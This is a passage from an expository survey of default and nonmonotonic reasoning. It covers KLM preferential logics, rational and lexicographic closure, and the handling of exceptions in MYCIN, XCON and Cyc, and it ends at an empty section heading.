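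The argument that Tweety flies because it is a bird and the argument that it does not fly because it is a penguin attack each other. Without an ordering, the grounded extension contains neither. If the rule about penguins has priority, only the penguin argument's attack succeeds, and we conclude that Tweety does not fly. Specificity can supply the ordering here, but it supplies none for Nixon and may supply the wrong one for George the chaplain. Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, also weighs arguments for and against a conclusion, and it too needs a way to decide which should prevail.

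## General laws of defeasible inference

Calling a logic "nonmonotonic" identifies only the law it breaks. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, asked which laws a sensible system of defeasible inference should obey. The logician Dov Gabbay had earlier raised a similar question and proposed three laws. With an answer, researchers could compare logics by the laws they obey, which are more general than the conclusions they give in the Nixon and Tweety examples.

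Kraus and colleagues write "if α, normally β" as

α |∼ β

so "birds normally fly" becomes Bird |∼ Flies. The formulas describe a single individual or situation. A knowledge base is a set of such rules, and strict rules limit which situations are possible at all. Whatever we know about Tweety goes into the condition. If Tweety is a yellow bird, asking whether Tweety flies means asking whether Bird ∧ Yellow |∼ Flies follows from the rules.

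The notation keeps the condition separate from the conclusion because moving the condition into the conclusion can change whether a rule is true. "Penguins normally fly" is false, but "normally, a bird either is not a penguin or flies" is true, because birds normally fly. McCarthy's abnormality predicate cannot distinguish the two rules, since "if it is a penguin and not abnormal, it flies" and "if it is not abnormal, then if it is a penguin, it flies" are logically equivalent. Distinguishing them in his system would require different priorities.

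### Six core rules

The central system in the paper, called P, has six rules:

1. Reflexivity: α |∼ α.
2. Left logical equivalence: if α and β are logically equivalent and α |∼ γ, then β |∼ γ. Only the meaning of a condition matters, not its wording.
3. Right weakening: if α |∼ β and β logically entails γ, then α |∼ γ.
4. And: if α |∼ β and α |∼ γ, then α |∼ β ∧ γ.
5. Or: if α |∼ γ and β |∼ γ, then α ∨ β |∼ γ.
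6. Cautious monotony: if α |∼ β and α |∼ γ, then α ∧ β |∼ γ.

Cautious monotony is a weaker form of ordinary monotonicity. If birds normally have wings and normally fly, then birds with wings normally fly. Once we have concluded that the bird Tweety flies, learning that it has wings should not change our minds, because we already expected it to have them. A program that follows this law need not revise its beliefs when an observation confirms them. David Makinson showed that Reiter's default logic sometimes breaks the law, even when all its default rules are normal.

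By the "or" rule, if robins normally fly and sparrows normally fly, then an animal that is a robin or a sparrow normally flies. Default logic breaks this rule too, which is why we could not use it to infer the likely hair colour of Boris, the man who was Swedish or Japanese.

"Or" fails if α |∼ γ is read as "if α is all I know, I should suppose γ". If a guard knows that the combination of a safe is an even number, somebody has probably leaked it, and the same holds if the guard knows that it is odd. But every guard knows that it is even or odd, so knowing this doesn't suggest a leak. Kraus and colleagues would reply that the condition in the rule should be written as "the guard knows that the number is even", not "the number is even".

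The penguin triangle consists of the defaults Penguin |∼ Bird, Penguin |∼ ¬Flies and Bird |∼ Flies. The six rules are enough to handle it, even when all three defaults have exceptions.

- Cautious monotony gives Penguin ∧ Bird |∼ ¬Flies, so a penguin that is a bird normally does not fly. The more specific rule has prevailed without a separate principle of specificity.
- Birds that are not penguins trivially satisfy "if it is a penguin, it does not fly". The "or" rule combines the two cases into Bird |∼ (Penguin → ¬Flies).
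- Since birds normally fly, "and" and right weakening give Bird |∼ ¬Penguin. Birds are normally not penguins, although nobody entered this.

The last step is harmless when rules express expectations, but not when they express duties. Suppose people should not eat with their fingers, but should do so when they eat asparagus. The same reasoning implies that people should not eat asparagus. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) discusses this as the "fallacy of the prohibited exception". James Delgrande's 2020 account avoids the fallacy but loses the general ban on eating with fingers, so nobody could check whether a diner had broken that ban.

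Adding either contraposition or the rule for chaining defaults (if α |∼ β and β |∼ γ, then α |∼ γ) would restore full monotonicity, which is why people find counterexamples to both rules so easily.

### Normal situations and tiny probabilities

Kraus and colleagues also use preferential models to describe what the rules mean. A preferential model is a set of possible states, some more normal than others. In such a model, α |∼ β holds when β is true in all the most normal states in which α is true.

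Two states are enough to model the penguin triangle. In the more normal state, Tweety is a bird that flies and is not a penguin. In the other, Tweety is both a bird and a penguin, and cannot fly. Birds normally fly in this model because Tweety flies in the most normal state where it is a bird. Tweety is a penguin only in the second state, so penguins normally do not fly.

The paper's main theorem is that a set of conclusions of the form α |∼ β obeys the six rules exactly when some preferential model generates it. (Models with infinitely many states must meet a technical condition that prevents an endless search for ever more normal states.) Anyone who accepts this picture of normality must therefore accept all six rules, and cannot derive any further rule of the same kind from it alone.

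Ernest Adams had reached the same rules by way of probability. In his account, a set of default rules entails α |∼ β if we can make the probability of β given α as close to 1 as we like by making the rules reliable enough. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that

if every rule in the set has probability at least 1 − δ, then P(β | α) ≥ 1 − ε

*What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor, 1992) gives a new proof that, for finite and consistent sets of rules, this kind of entailment agrees with the six rules.

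Adams's definition allows us to conjoin conclusions, which a fixed threshold does not. The exceptions to two conclusions can still add up, but we can compensate by requiring more reliable rules. For the conjunction to have a probability of at least 0.99, it is enough for each conclusion to have a probability of 0.995. With a fixed threshold of 90%, we cannot require the rules to be more reliable than that.

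Cautious monotony also fails at a fixed threshold, such as 90%. Suppose 90 of 100 birds have wings and 90 fly, and the ten that do not fly all have wings. Then only 80 of the 90 winged birds fly, or about 89%. In general, if a share δ of birds lack wings and a share δ do not fly, the share of winged birds that do not fly can be as high as δ/(1 − δ), which tends to 0 as δ does.

This justifies the rules for ideal defaults, but the defaults in a real knowledge base have some fixed rate of exceptions, so a program that conjoins hundreds of conclusions can still run into the lottery paradox. Even so, two very different accounts lead to the same rules. Giordano, Gliozzi and colleagues report in *Analytic Tableaux Calculi for KLM Logics of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that researchers have widely accepted these rules as the "conservative core" of default reasoning.

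### Red birds

The core rules are too conservative. They do not allow us to infer "red birds normally fly" from "birds normally fly". In a preferential model where the most normal bird is brown and flies, while a less normal one is red and does not, "birds normally fly" is true but "red birds normally fly" is false. Lehmann and Magidor object that without information about the influence of colour, it is sensible to assume that it has none. Under the core rules, someone would have to enter separate rules for red birds, small birds, small red birds, and so on.

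Their remedy is a further law, rational monotony:

if α |∼ γ, and it is not the case that α |∼ ¬β, then α ∧ β |∼ γ

We should withdraw a conclusion only when we learn something we had expected to be false. For example, if birds normally fly, then red birds normally fly too, unless birds are normally not red. The models that match this law are ranked, meaning that their states fall into levels of normality, with any state on a lower level more normal than any state on a higher one.

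A weaker law of the same kind is hard to reject. If we would give up a conclusion on learning β and also on learning ¬β, we should not hold it now. Circumscription can violate this law too. Suppose we assume that as few things as possible are special, while holding fixed which things are beautiful. We conclude that a certain vase is not special. If we then learn that the vase is special if and only if it is beautiful, there are two minimal models, one in which it is both and one in which it is neither, so we lose the conclusion. We also lose it if we instead learn the negation of this, that the vase is exactly one of the two.

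### Objections to rational monotony

Rational monotony itself is more controversial. Pollock and others had objected to a similar principle for counterfactual conditionals, such as "if I had struck the match, it would have lit". Lehmann and Magidor recommend considering those objections but deny that they apply to default rules.

Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* (1995), discusses a harder case, which we can illustrate with three ferries, A, B and C, that normally run. We learn that either A and B are both out of service or C is. If we follow Poole and treat these possibilities as equally plausible, we can't tell whether A is running, but we can conclude that A and B are either both running or both out of service. Now we learn that A is out of service. This doesn't contradict anything we had concluded, so by rational monotony we should keep our conclusion and infer that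 B is out of service too. But we know only that A and at least one of the other ferries are out of service, which gives us no more reason to suspect B than C.

Lehmann keeps the law but changes the first step. One failure is more plausible than two, so we should have concluded from the first report that only C was out of service. The news about A then contradicts what we expected, and the law no longer requires us to keep any of our earlier conclusions. This is sensible if ferries fail independently, but less so if A and B leave from the same harbour and one storm can stop both.

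Undercutting defeaters cause a different difficulty. If a vase looks red, we conclude that it is red, but we would withdraw this conclusion on learning that a red lamp was shining on it. Rational monotony then implies that we already expected there to be no red lamp. Lehmann points out that Reiter's semi-normal rules instead let us use a rule as long as nothing is known against it, without believing that the obstacle is absent. The expectation that rational monotony requires seems fair for the vase, since anyone who trusts its appearance is in effect assuming there is no red lamp. It is harder to accept for a program that has rules with hundreds of possible obstacles, because by the "and" rule the program must also infer that none of them will occur.

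Probability gives the law some support. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1990), consider a series of probability distributions in which the exceptions to the rules become ever rarer. By elementary probability,

P(¬Flies | Bird ∧ Red) ≤ P(¬Flies | Bird) / P(Red | Bird)

If the share of birds that are red converges to a value above zero, the right-hand side goes to zero along with the share of birds that do not fly, so red birds normally fly. If the share of red birds converges to zero, birds are normally not red. The law can fail only if the share does not converge. However, a knowledge base seldom determines a single series. If several are compatible with it, only the core rules are guaranteed to hold.

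This is also why adding rational monotony does not by itself solve the problem of red birds. The law requires that either red birds normally fly or birds are normally not red, but it does not determine which. Lehmann and Magidor prove that the conclusions that hold in every ranked model of a knowledge base are exactly those that follow from the core rules. To draw more conclusions, we have to choose one ranking.

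### Ranking four rules

Rational closure chooses the ranking that treats every situation as being as normal as the rules allow. Judea Pearl published a nearly equivalent method, System Z, in 1990, and the two sort the rules into the same levels. Consider these four rules:

- Birds fly.
- Birds have wings.
- Penguins are birds.
- Penguins do not fly.

To rank them, we temporarily treat all four as strict rules and check whether each rule's condition is consistent with them. A bird can satisfy all four, provided it is not a penguin, so the two rules about birds have rank 0. A penguin would have to fly and not fly, so the two rules about penguins are exceptional. We set the rank 0 rules aside and repeat the check with the others. A penguin can be a bird that does not fly, so the two penguin rules have rank 1, and no rules remain to be ranked.

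| Rule | Is its condition consistent with all four rules? | Is it consistent with the last two? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | Yes | No need to check | 0 |
| Birds have wings | Yes | No need to check | 0 |
| Penguins are birds | No | Yes | 1 |
| Penguins do not fly | No | Yes | 1 |

To find out whether α |∼ β, we discard rules, starting from the lowest rank, until α is consistent with those that remain. The answer is yes if α ∧ ¬β is inconsistent with the remaining rules.

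The method concludes that red birds fly after two checks. A red bird is consistent with the four rules together, but a red bird that does not fly is not. Colour makes no difference because no rule mentions it. The method needs three checks to conclude that penguins do not fly. A penguin is inconsistent with the four rules together, so we discard the two of rank 0. A penguin is consistent with the remaining two, but a penguin that flies is not.

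Ranking the rules took six checks, four in the first round and two in the second, so the question about penguins needs nine in all. Ranking n rules takes at most n(n + 1)/2 checks, which is about half a million for a thousand rules, but a program has to rank them only once. In the worst case, each check can be as hard as solving a large sudoku. For simple rules like these four, a program can check consistency in time proportional to their total length. This is a large improvement on Reiter's logic, where choosing which rules to apply is a second source of difficulty.

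Rational closure also gives no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. Both rules about him have rank 0, and a Republican Quaker can't satisfy both, so we discard them. Some of its conclusions are more doubtful. If we add that rich people are normally Republicans, it follows that Quakers are normally not rich, which Lehmann and Magidor admit is debatable.

### How penguins lose their wings

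Rational closure also does not let us conclude that penguins have wings. We again discard the rank 0 rules, because a penguin is inconsistent with the full set, and "birds have wings" is one of those rules. A penguin without wings is consistent with the two remaining rules. We therefore cannot infer any of the typical properties of birds for penguins, even though the conflict was only about flight.

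Researchers call this the drowning problem, and it recurs at each level of exceptions. In an example from *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* (2026), drug users are an exceptional group of young people, and controlled drug users are an exceptional group of drug users. The rule that drug users are typically young has rank 1, so it does not apply to controlled drug users, although their exceptional trait has nothing to do with age.

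Lehmann and Magidor defend this caution with an example. Swedes are typically tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. They think we should not expect him to be blond. If we later learn that short Swedes are typically blond, we can add that as a rule. But if the system already assumed it, and we learned that only half of short Swedes are blond, we could not correct the error, because the opposite rule, "short Swedes are typically not blond", would also be false.

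The defence is sound for a language that contains only positive rules of the form "if α, normally β", but it can require more repetition than expected. If a knowledge base lists fifty typical properties of birds and penguins lack only one, someone has to enter the other forty-nine again for penguins, and then again for ostriches.

### Counting broken rules

In his 1995 paper, Lehmann traces the disagreement to two readings of a default. On the prototypical reading, "birds have wings" describes typical birds, so it does not apply to penguins, which are atypical. On the presumptive reading, we presume any bird has wings unless there is evidence that it does not. He regards rational closure as correct for the first reading and proposes the lexicographic closure for the second. According to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, Salem Benferhat and colleagues had independently proposed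 the same construction in 1993.

The method uses the same ranks but compares situations by how many rules they break at each rank, starting with the highest. The name comes from this order of comparison, which works like alphabetical order. These are the four best cases for Tweety the penguin:

| Tweety the penguin | Rank 1 rules broken | Rank 0 rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| A bird with wings that does not fly | 0 | 1 |
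| A bird without wings that does not fly | 0 | 2 |
| A bird with wings that flies | 1 | 0 |
| Not a bird, and does not fly | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the most normal, so under lexicographic closure Tweety has wings and does not fly. Rational closure compares situations only by the highest rank at which they break a rule, so it treats the first two rows as equally normal. Apart from rules whose conditions can never hold, lexicographic closure keeps every conclusion of rational closure and adds more. It also obeys rational monotony.

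The extra conclusions take more computation. Deciding whether one follows is complete for the class Pᴺᴾ, the problems a computer could solve quickly if it could repeatedly consult a device that answered any NP question instantly. A program may have to compare very many sets of rules, whereas rational closure drops whole ranks. Lehmann describes rational closure as a "quick and dirty approximation" to his method.

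The results also depend on the wording of the rules. If we replace the two rules about birds with the single rule "birds fly and have wings", a penguin that does not fly breaks it whether or not it has wings, so we again cannot infer that penguins have wings. Rational closure gives the same answers for both versions.

Even adding a rule that already follows from the knowledge base can remove a conclusion. Suppose ferries A and B normally run. If A is out of service, we can still conclude that B runs. The two rules also imply that normally either both ferries run or neither does. If we add this as a third rule and A is out of service, two rules are broken whether or not B runs, so we can no longer conclude that it does. In rational closure, adding any of its conclusions to the knowledge base doesn't change what follows.

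The example of the Swedes also counts against the lexicographic closure, which does lead us to expect that Jon is blond. How good this guess is depends on whether height and hair colour are independent, which the rules do not specify. Lehmann calls his assumption a "presumption of independence". It is right to presume that penguins have wings even though they do not fly, but the same presumption would be wrong for a trait that birds have only because they fly.

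Goldszmidt and colleagues use another method to recover the conclusion that penguins have wings. Among the probability distributions that satisfy the rules, they choose the one with maximum entropy, which is as evenly spread as the rules permit. For a set of rules like our four, this amounts to adding a penalty for each rule a situation breaks. A rule's penalty is one more than the lowest total penalty of any situation in which its condition and conclusion are both true. The rules about birds have a penalty of 1 each, and those about penguins have a penalty of 2 each. A penguin with wings that does not fly has a total penalty of 1, and every other kind of penguin has at least 2, so we conclude that penguins have wings.

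The two methods give different answers, neither obviously right, if we learn that a certain penguin either flies or lacks wings. The lexicographic closure implies that it lacks wings and does not fly, because it ranks breaking any number of rules about birds as better than breaking one about penguins. With penalties, breaking both rules about birds is exactly as bad as breaking one about penguins, so the method doesn't settle whether the penguin flies or lacks wings.

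### Recent extensions, and whether people reason this way

Recent work has mostly extended these methods to other languages without changing how they compare. The 2026 paper with the drug-user example applies rational closure to a simple ontology language. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) extends both rational and lexicographic closure to knowledge bases that record several points of view. Again, only lexicographic closure avoids the drowning problem, and deciding what follows under it is still Pᴺᴾ-complete.

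Other researchers have connected the closures to answer set programming. *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes a program that uses the solver clingo to rank the rules and answer simple queries by rational closure. In *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025), either closure can be used to rank answer sets by preference. Users can also assign the ranks by hand, though automatic ranking was meant to save them that work.

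Whether people reason by these laws is a separate question. Rational closure implies that information about normal cases is never relevant to abnormal ones. Lehmann and Magidor wondered whether people follow this rule, and said they did not know how people would judge the case of the short Swede. They also doubted that AI systems should copy people here, because people handle statistical information badly.

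Familiar examples are a poor test of the laws. Lehmann uses meaningless letters in his examples because once the letters stand for penguins and wings, nobody can tell whether an answer comes from the form of the rules or from knowledge of the world. Most people who read the four rules about birds already know that penguins have wings, so giving that answer would be no evidence that they had counted broken rules.

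## Exceptions in hand-built rule systems: MYCIN, XCON and Cyc

Researchers mostly tested the logics described so far on examples a few lines long. In the same years, other people were building programs for practical work with hundreds or thousands of rules, many of which had exceptions. Two of these programs, MYCIN and XCON, were expert systems, which are meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge and ability in one field. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections, and XCON worked out how to assemble computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began in 1984, extended the approach from a single field to everyday knowledge.

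### Matching, choosing and acting

A rule-based system keeps its rules separate from the program that applies them. Each rule has a pattern and an action, and a working memory holds the facts of the current case. In a typical design, the program repeats three steps:

1. Find every rule whose pattern matches the facts in the working memory.
2. Choose one of these rules.
3. Carry out its action, which usually adds a fact or changes one.

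The program handles exceptions when it chooses which rule to apply. It may choose by priorities that the author has set, by how recent the matching facts are, or by how many conditions each rule has. If it prefers rules with more conditions, an author can deal with penguins by adding a rule for birds that are penguins, without changing the rule for birds. This only approximates specificity, since the program counts conditions instead of comparing classes. An author can also add a rule that unintentionally overrides an older one they have never read.

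MYCIN worked backwards instead. It started from a question, such as which organism was causing an infection, and looked for rules whose conclusions could help answer it. It then checked whether the conditions of those rules held, asking the doctor if necessary. It combined the evidence from all the rules that applied, so it did not have to choose a single one.

### Certainty factors

The specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to". *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the system's developers, contrasts this with DENDRAL, an earlier program that interpreted mass spectrometry data. DENDRAL's rules expressed no uncertainty, and its developers could nest them so that contradictory evidence never arose. MYCIN's developers found no such arrangement for infections. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan therefore gave each uncertain rule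 a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that Rich later borrowed for her default rules.

Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (2016) explains that a certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes someone's belief in a conclusion. A positive factor raises the belief and a negative one lowers it. A factor of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the conclusion is true half the time.

His example is about a Mr Holmes, whose neighbours telephone to report that his burglar alarm is ringing. Dr Watson is a practical joker, and Mrs Gibbons is more reliable. Holmes has three rules:

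- If Watson calls, the alarm is ringing (0.5).
- If Gibbons calls, the alarm is ringing (0.9).
- If the alarm is ringing, there has been a burglary (0.99).

Two positive factors x and y for the same conclusion combine as x + y − xy. If both neighbours call, the factor for the alarm is

0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95

Each new piece of evidence closes part of the gap between the current value and 1. The factors along a chain multiply, as in Rich's system, so the factor for a burglary is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

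In Heckerman's view, uncertain rules hide exceptions. A certainty factor on a rule about an alarm, like the 95% figure for crossing by rowboat, allows for whatever might keep the alarm silent without listing it. However, the system loses any information about when the exceptions occur.

Suppose Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can set off his alarm. He should now be surer that the alarm is ringing but less sure that there has been a burglary, because the earthquake would explain the ringing. If we add a rule that leads from earthquakes to the alarm, the system raises the certainty factor for the alarm and, as a result, for the burglary. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries, with a factor of −0.7, doesn't fix this, because it would also lower Holmes's belief in a burglary on a day when nobody had called and the earthquake was irrelevant.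 To get every case right, someone has to write a separate rule for each combination of observations, which means eight rules for three yes-or-no observations and more than a million for twenty.

MYCIN's developers found a simpler fault in practice. The program originally subtracted the total evidence against a hypothesis from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring the support to about 0.999, and one opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. Since MYCIN disregarded values below 0.2, a single piece of contrary evidence could cancel any number of supporting rules. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller total, which here gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99.

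The numbers also mixed likelihood with importance. One rule suggested treating burned patients for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that can infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Like the generic statement about mosquitoes and the West Nile virus, this rule reflects harm as well as frequency, and a single number does not show how much each contributes.

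None of this did much damage to MYCIN's advice, which its developers judged excellent even though about 440 of the program's 500 rules had certainty factors. One reason is that MYCIN only had to identify a group of leading hypotheses. According to the chapter, there would be grounds for doubt if it had needed to pick the single best diagnosis. Shortliffe himself later favoured networks of probabilities like Pearl's, which can represent how an earthquake explains away the alarm. He and Heckerman recommend them in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which also sets out the limits of certainty factors.

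### Where MYCIN's knowledge ended

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases, yet nobody had put it into regular use. McCarthy calls such programs "brittle", meaning they are difficult to extend beyond what their designers intended and usually do not recognize their own limitations.

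His main example is cholera. If a doctor reports cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. This can happen even if every rule about tetracycline is true, because the advice assumes that somebody is treating the diarrhoea, and MYCIN had no record of that assumption.

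Adding one would have been hard. MYCIN's variables stood for things like bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not for illness or death. If a doctor entered that the patient was dead, the program returned "unrecognized response". It returned the same message for bacteria that researchers came to understand only after MYCIN was complete, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease.

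The specialists McCarthy consulted disagreed about how much this mattered. Some would have let doctors use the program if someone kept it up to date with new tests and drugs. Others thought it was not even close to usable, because it had no way to detect its own limits. McCarthy suspected that the second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of assuming their users are idiots, since a doctor would presumably know that treating cholera takes more than an antibiotic. On that view, MYCIN worked well as long as the doctor using it supplied the common sense.

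### XCON and the cost of change

XCON went into regular use in 1981 under its original name, R1. Digital let customers choose from many options, so most of the computers it sold were unique. A typical computer had about 90 components, and XCON's rules described how they could fit together.

Digital designed its own computers, so it could in principle find out every constraint on them, but the constraints kept changing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital was rewriting it in a new rule language, RIME.

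Wright (1993) gives a similar estimate from Digital that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. He considers the work of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback that appeared after the program went into use.

An unforeseen exception creates much the same work for the people who maintain the rules as a new product does, because they have to find every rule it affects. Digital could manage this because the field was narrow and the company could check a configuration against its own specifications, whereas there are no such specifications for everyday life.

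### The plan for Cyc

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quote McCarthy's complaint about brittleness and propose to remedy it by building a large knowledge base of real-world facts and rules of thumb over the coming decade. They argue that when specialist knowledge fails, people fall back on more general knowledge or on an analogy with another field. A doctor who has run out of rules might think of the disease as an invading army and try to contain it. A program could do the same if its knowledge base contained enough about armies.

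They also expected the work to get easier as the knowledge base grew. They took from Minsky the idea that people learn a new thing by finding something similar they already know and recording the exceptions. An author could likewise copy a similar entry and edit it, and the more entries there were, the closer the nearest match would be.

One of their own examples suggests how slow the work could be. The team distinguished six possible meanings of the seemingly simple sentence "Grebes have small wings," including that the wings are small in absolute terms, small for a water bird, or small for the size of the grebe. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than those of a typical water bird.

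Ten years later, a second article, *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), reported that a person-century of effort had gone into the project. Lenat had meant the first million axioms to give the program enough knowledge to gather more by reading and machine learning from the mid-1990s. He writes that he and Shepherd had known from the start that they had little chance of success, but saw no alternative. The later figures below come from *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023, shortly before Lenat's death that August.

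| | 1995 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions written by hand | About 1 million | Tens of millions |
| Work | 100 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Named contexts | Hundreds | About 10,000 |

### Four changes of design

Lenat's examples of assertions in Cyc include "you have to be awake to eat" and "you can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts". He notes that such assertions are true only by default. The team changed its method of handling defaults several times.

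At first every assertion in Cyc had a certainty factor. If you can see a person, you can very likely see their nose but not their heart, but nobody knows whether the figure is 0.99982 or something else. Rule writers chose the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule slightly override another. Because any two numbers can be compared, this choice also ranked the rule against every other rule in the base, including rules its writer had never seen. Lenat considered this unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team kept numbers only where there were real statistics.

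Cyc now treats nearly every assertion as true by default. If two assertions need ranking, an author adds a third that compares them, stating, for example, that an assertion about noses fails more often than one about hearts. Unlike a number attached to each assertion, this comparison affects only the two assertions it mentions.

The third change was to add contexts. The team had originally removed as much context as possible from each assertion and put all the assertions in one large pool. Later they placed each assertion in one or more contexts, also called microtheories. A microtheory is a set of assertions together with the assumptions they share, such as that the year is 2023. Cyc's *Star Wars* microtheory can list several Jedi, and its real-world microtheory can contain the assertion that there are none, without a contradiction. When Cyc moves an assertion to a new context, it attaches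 to the assertion any assumptions from the old context that the new one does not share.

Finally, Cyc now gathers the arguments it can find for and against each possible answer, instead of treating one derivation as conclusive. It then applies further rules about which arguments to prefer, much as ASPIC+ uses an ordering. One of these rules favors the more specific argument. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc has an argument for each language and prefers the one for Basque. It also has an argument that Fred does not speak Basque, since comparatively few people do, but that argument is very general and therefore weak.

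### Noses and hearts

The everyday context for the assertion about noses and hearts assumes, among other things, that the people are sighted and more or less healthy, and that there is enough light. In total darkness, nobody can see anything. In a single pool of assertions, this would contradict the claim that one can see people's noses. With contexts, that claim arrives in the dark with its assumptions attached:

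If there is enough light, and the observer is sighted, and …, the observer can see the other person's nose.

Because there is not enough light, nothing follows about the nose, and the answer comes from the assertion about darkness. Hearts cause no conflict because they are also invisible in the dark.

Surgery is a harder case, because the surgeon can see the patient's heart during a heart operation. If somebody has recorded that the everyday context assumes closed chests, the assertion that hearts cannot be seen carries that condition and does not apply to the patient. Otherwise, Cyc has an argument that the surgeon cannot see the heart. To reject it, Cyc needs an opposing argument from an assertion about surgery and a preference for the more specific argument. Either the context or the opposing argument can therefore handle the exception, provided that someone has entered the information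 it needs.

The assertion "During heart surgery, people can see hearts" is too broad, because the surgeon cannot see the nurse's heart. The exception should cover only the patient, and the everyday assertion that people cannot see hearts must still apply to everyone else in the room. If the lights then fail, the surgeon cannot see the patient's heart either. Preferring the more specific rule does not settle this case, because neither darkness nor surgery is a special case of the other. Cyc would reach the right conclusion if the author of the surgery context had recorded that it, too, assumes enough light.

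The dots in the condition above are another instance of the qualification problem. Contexts make the problem much easier to handle, because a single list of assumptions serves every assertion in the context, but the list is still incomplete. Lenat and Marcus make this point about the context of a car accident, where one could describe the position of every blade of grass. Nearly all such details are irrelevant, but whoever writes the context has to judge in advance which ones matter.

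### Why such systems fell short

The evidence that unlisted exceptions were the main obstacle is weak, although they are the most obvious explanation. Cyc can use a default without a complete list of exceptions, and authors can add exceptions later, and exceptions to those. For example, teachers typically sit for much of the day, gym teachers do not, and a particular gym teacher may do so while recovering from an injury. Defaults also saved the team a great deal of writing. Cyc included about a thousand occupations, and one assertion that any two are more or less independent, unless one is a kind of the other, replaced about a million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons". A missing exception can still lead to a wrong answer, and neither Lenat nor Lenat and Marcus report how often this happened, which is a serious omission.

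There is firmer evidence for interaction between rules, at least for certainty factors. Heckerman's earthquake example shows that individually reasonable rules can give a bad answer together, and that adding another rule can move the error instead of removing it. XCON's upkeep is weaker evidence, because some of the changes were due to new products rather than to interactions between rules. The Cyc team built a tool that shows an author any existing knowledge that seems to contradict a new assertion. This helps with the example of noses in the dark, but it would not help with Reiter and Criscuolo's dropout example, where the rules combine badly without contradicting each other.

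MYCIN's advice on cholera and the redesign of Cyc both suggest that unstated context caused problems, and the two systems had little else in common. The redesign is the better evidence, since the team would have needed a strong reason to reorganize hundreds of thousands of assertions. But the team kept contexts for decades afterwards and greatly increased their number, which suggests that they worked. Missing context therefore explains why the original design failed better than it explains what Cyc still lacked in 2023.

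The strongest evidence that inference in Cyc was slow comes from Lenat himself. Cyc's language is meant to express anything people say, and no known general method reasons quickly in a language like that. Cyc therefore relies on more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, up from 20 in 1989. One works out in advance everything that follows from chains of "is located in", so that Cyc can immediately answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat discloses in a footnote that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The team had "quietly" turned it off about ten years before he wrote, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

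If Cyc runs out of time before finding the argument against a conclusion, the result is the same as if nobody had entered the exception. Reiter and Criscuolo's proposal to stop looking for exceptions after a fixed number of steps carries the same risk.

Lenat and Marcus acknowledge a further weakness in long arguments. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and many of those steps are only usually true. If each step held in 99% of the cases where all the earlier ones held, the whole argument would hold in only about 37% of cases.

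The labour of entering knowledge is the easiest cause to quantify. In 1995 Cyc had about 10,000 hand-written axioms for each person-year of work. If "tens of millions" in 2023 meant 20 million, the rate over the whole project was the same, and if it meant 60 million, the rate had tripled. The measure is crude, because the two counts may not be comparable and some of the time went into software. Even so, there is no sign that the program ever began to learn the rest by itself. People were still checking by hand whether each axiom was true by default, how far they could generalize it, and which contexts it belonged in. Experiments with larger teams generally lowered total output. Much of the labour went into exceptions and contexts, so this cause is not independent of the others.

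These systems also did not correct their rules from data. MYCIN collected information about each patient but never compared two patients' infections, so, as McCarthy observed, making it learn from experience would have been difficult. A few of its certainty factors came from published statistics, such as those on age and meningitis, but most came from specialists' judgment. In Cyc, too, an author judged whether an assertion was true by default. If the author was wrong, the error remained until someone noticed it.

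Lenat had considered learning from data but rejected it as a starting point. He argued that a program could not learn much from text until it had a large stock of common sense, because writers leave out what everyone knows. He and Marcus later conceded that chatbots trained on text could converse about almost anything, while Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and its reasoning often too slow. The chatbots' success is strong evidence that a program can learn from text without hand-entered axioms. It is weaker evidence about exceptions, since a program can have broad knowledge and still apply a default where it should not.

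### The defence, and where Cyc found use

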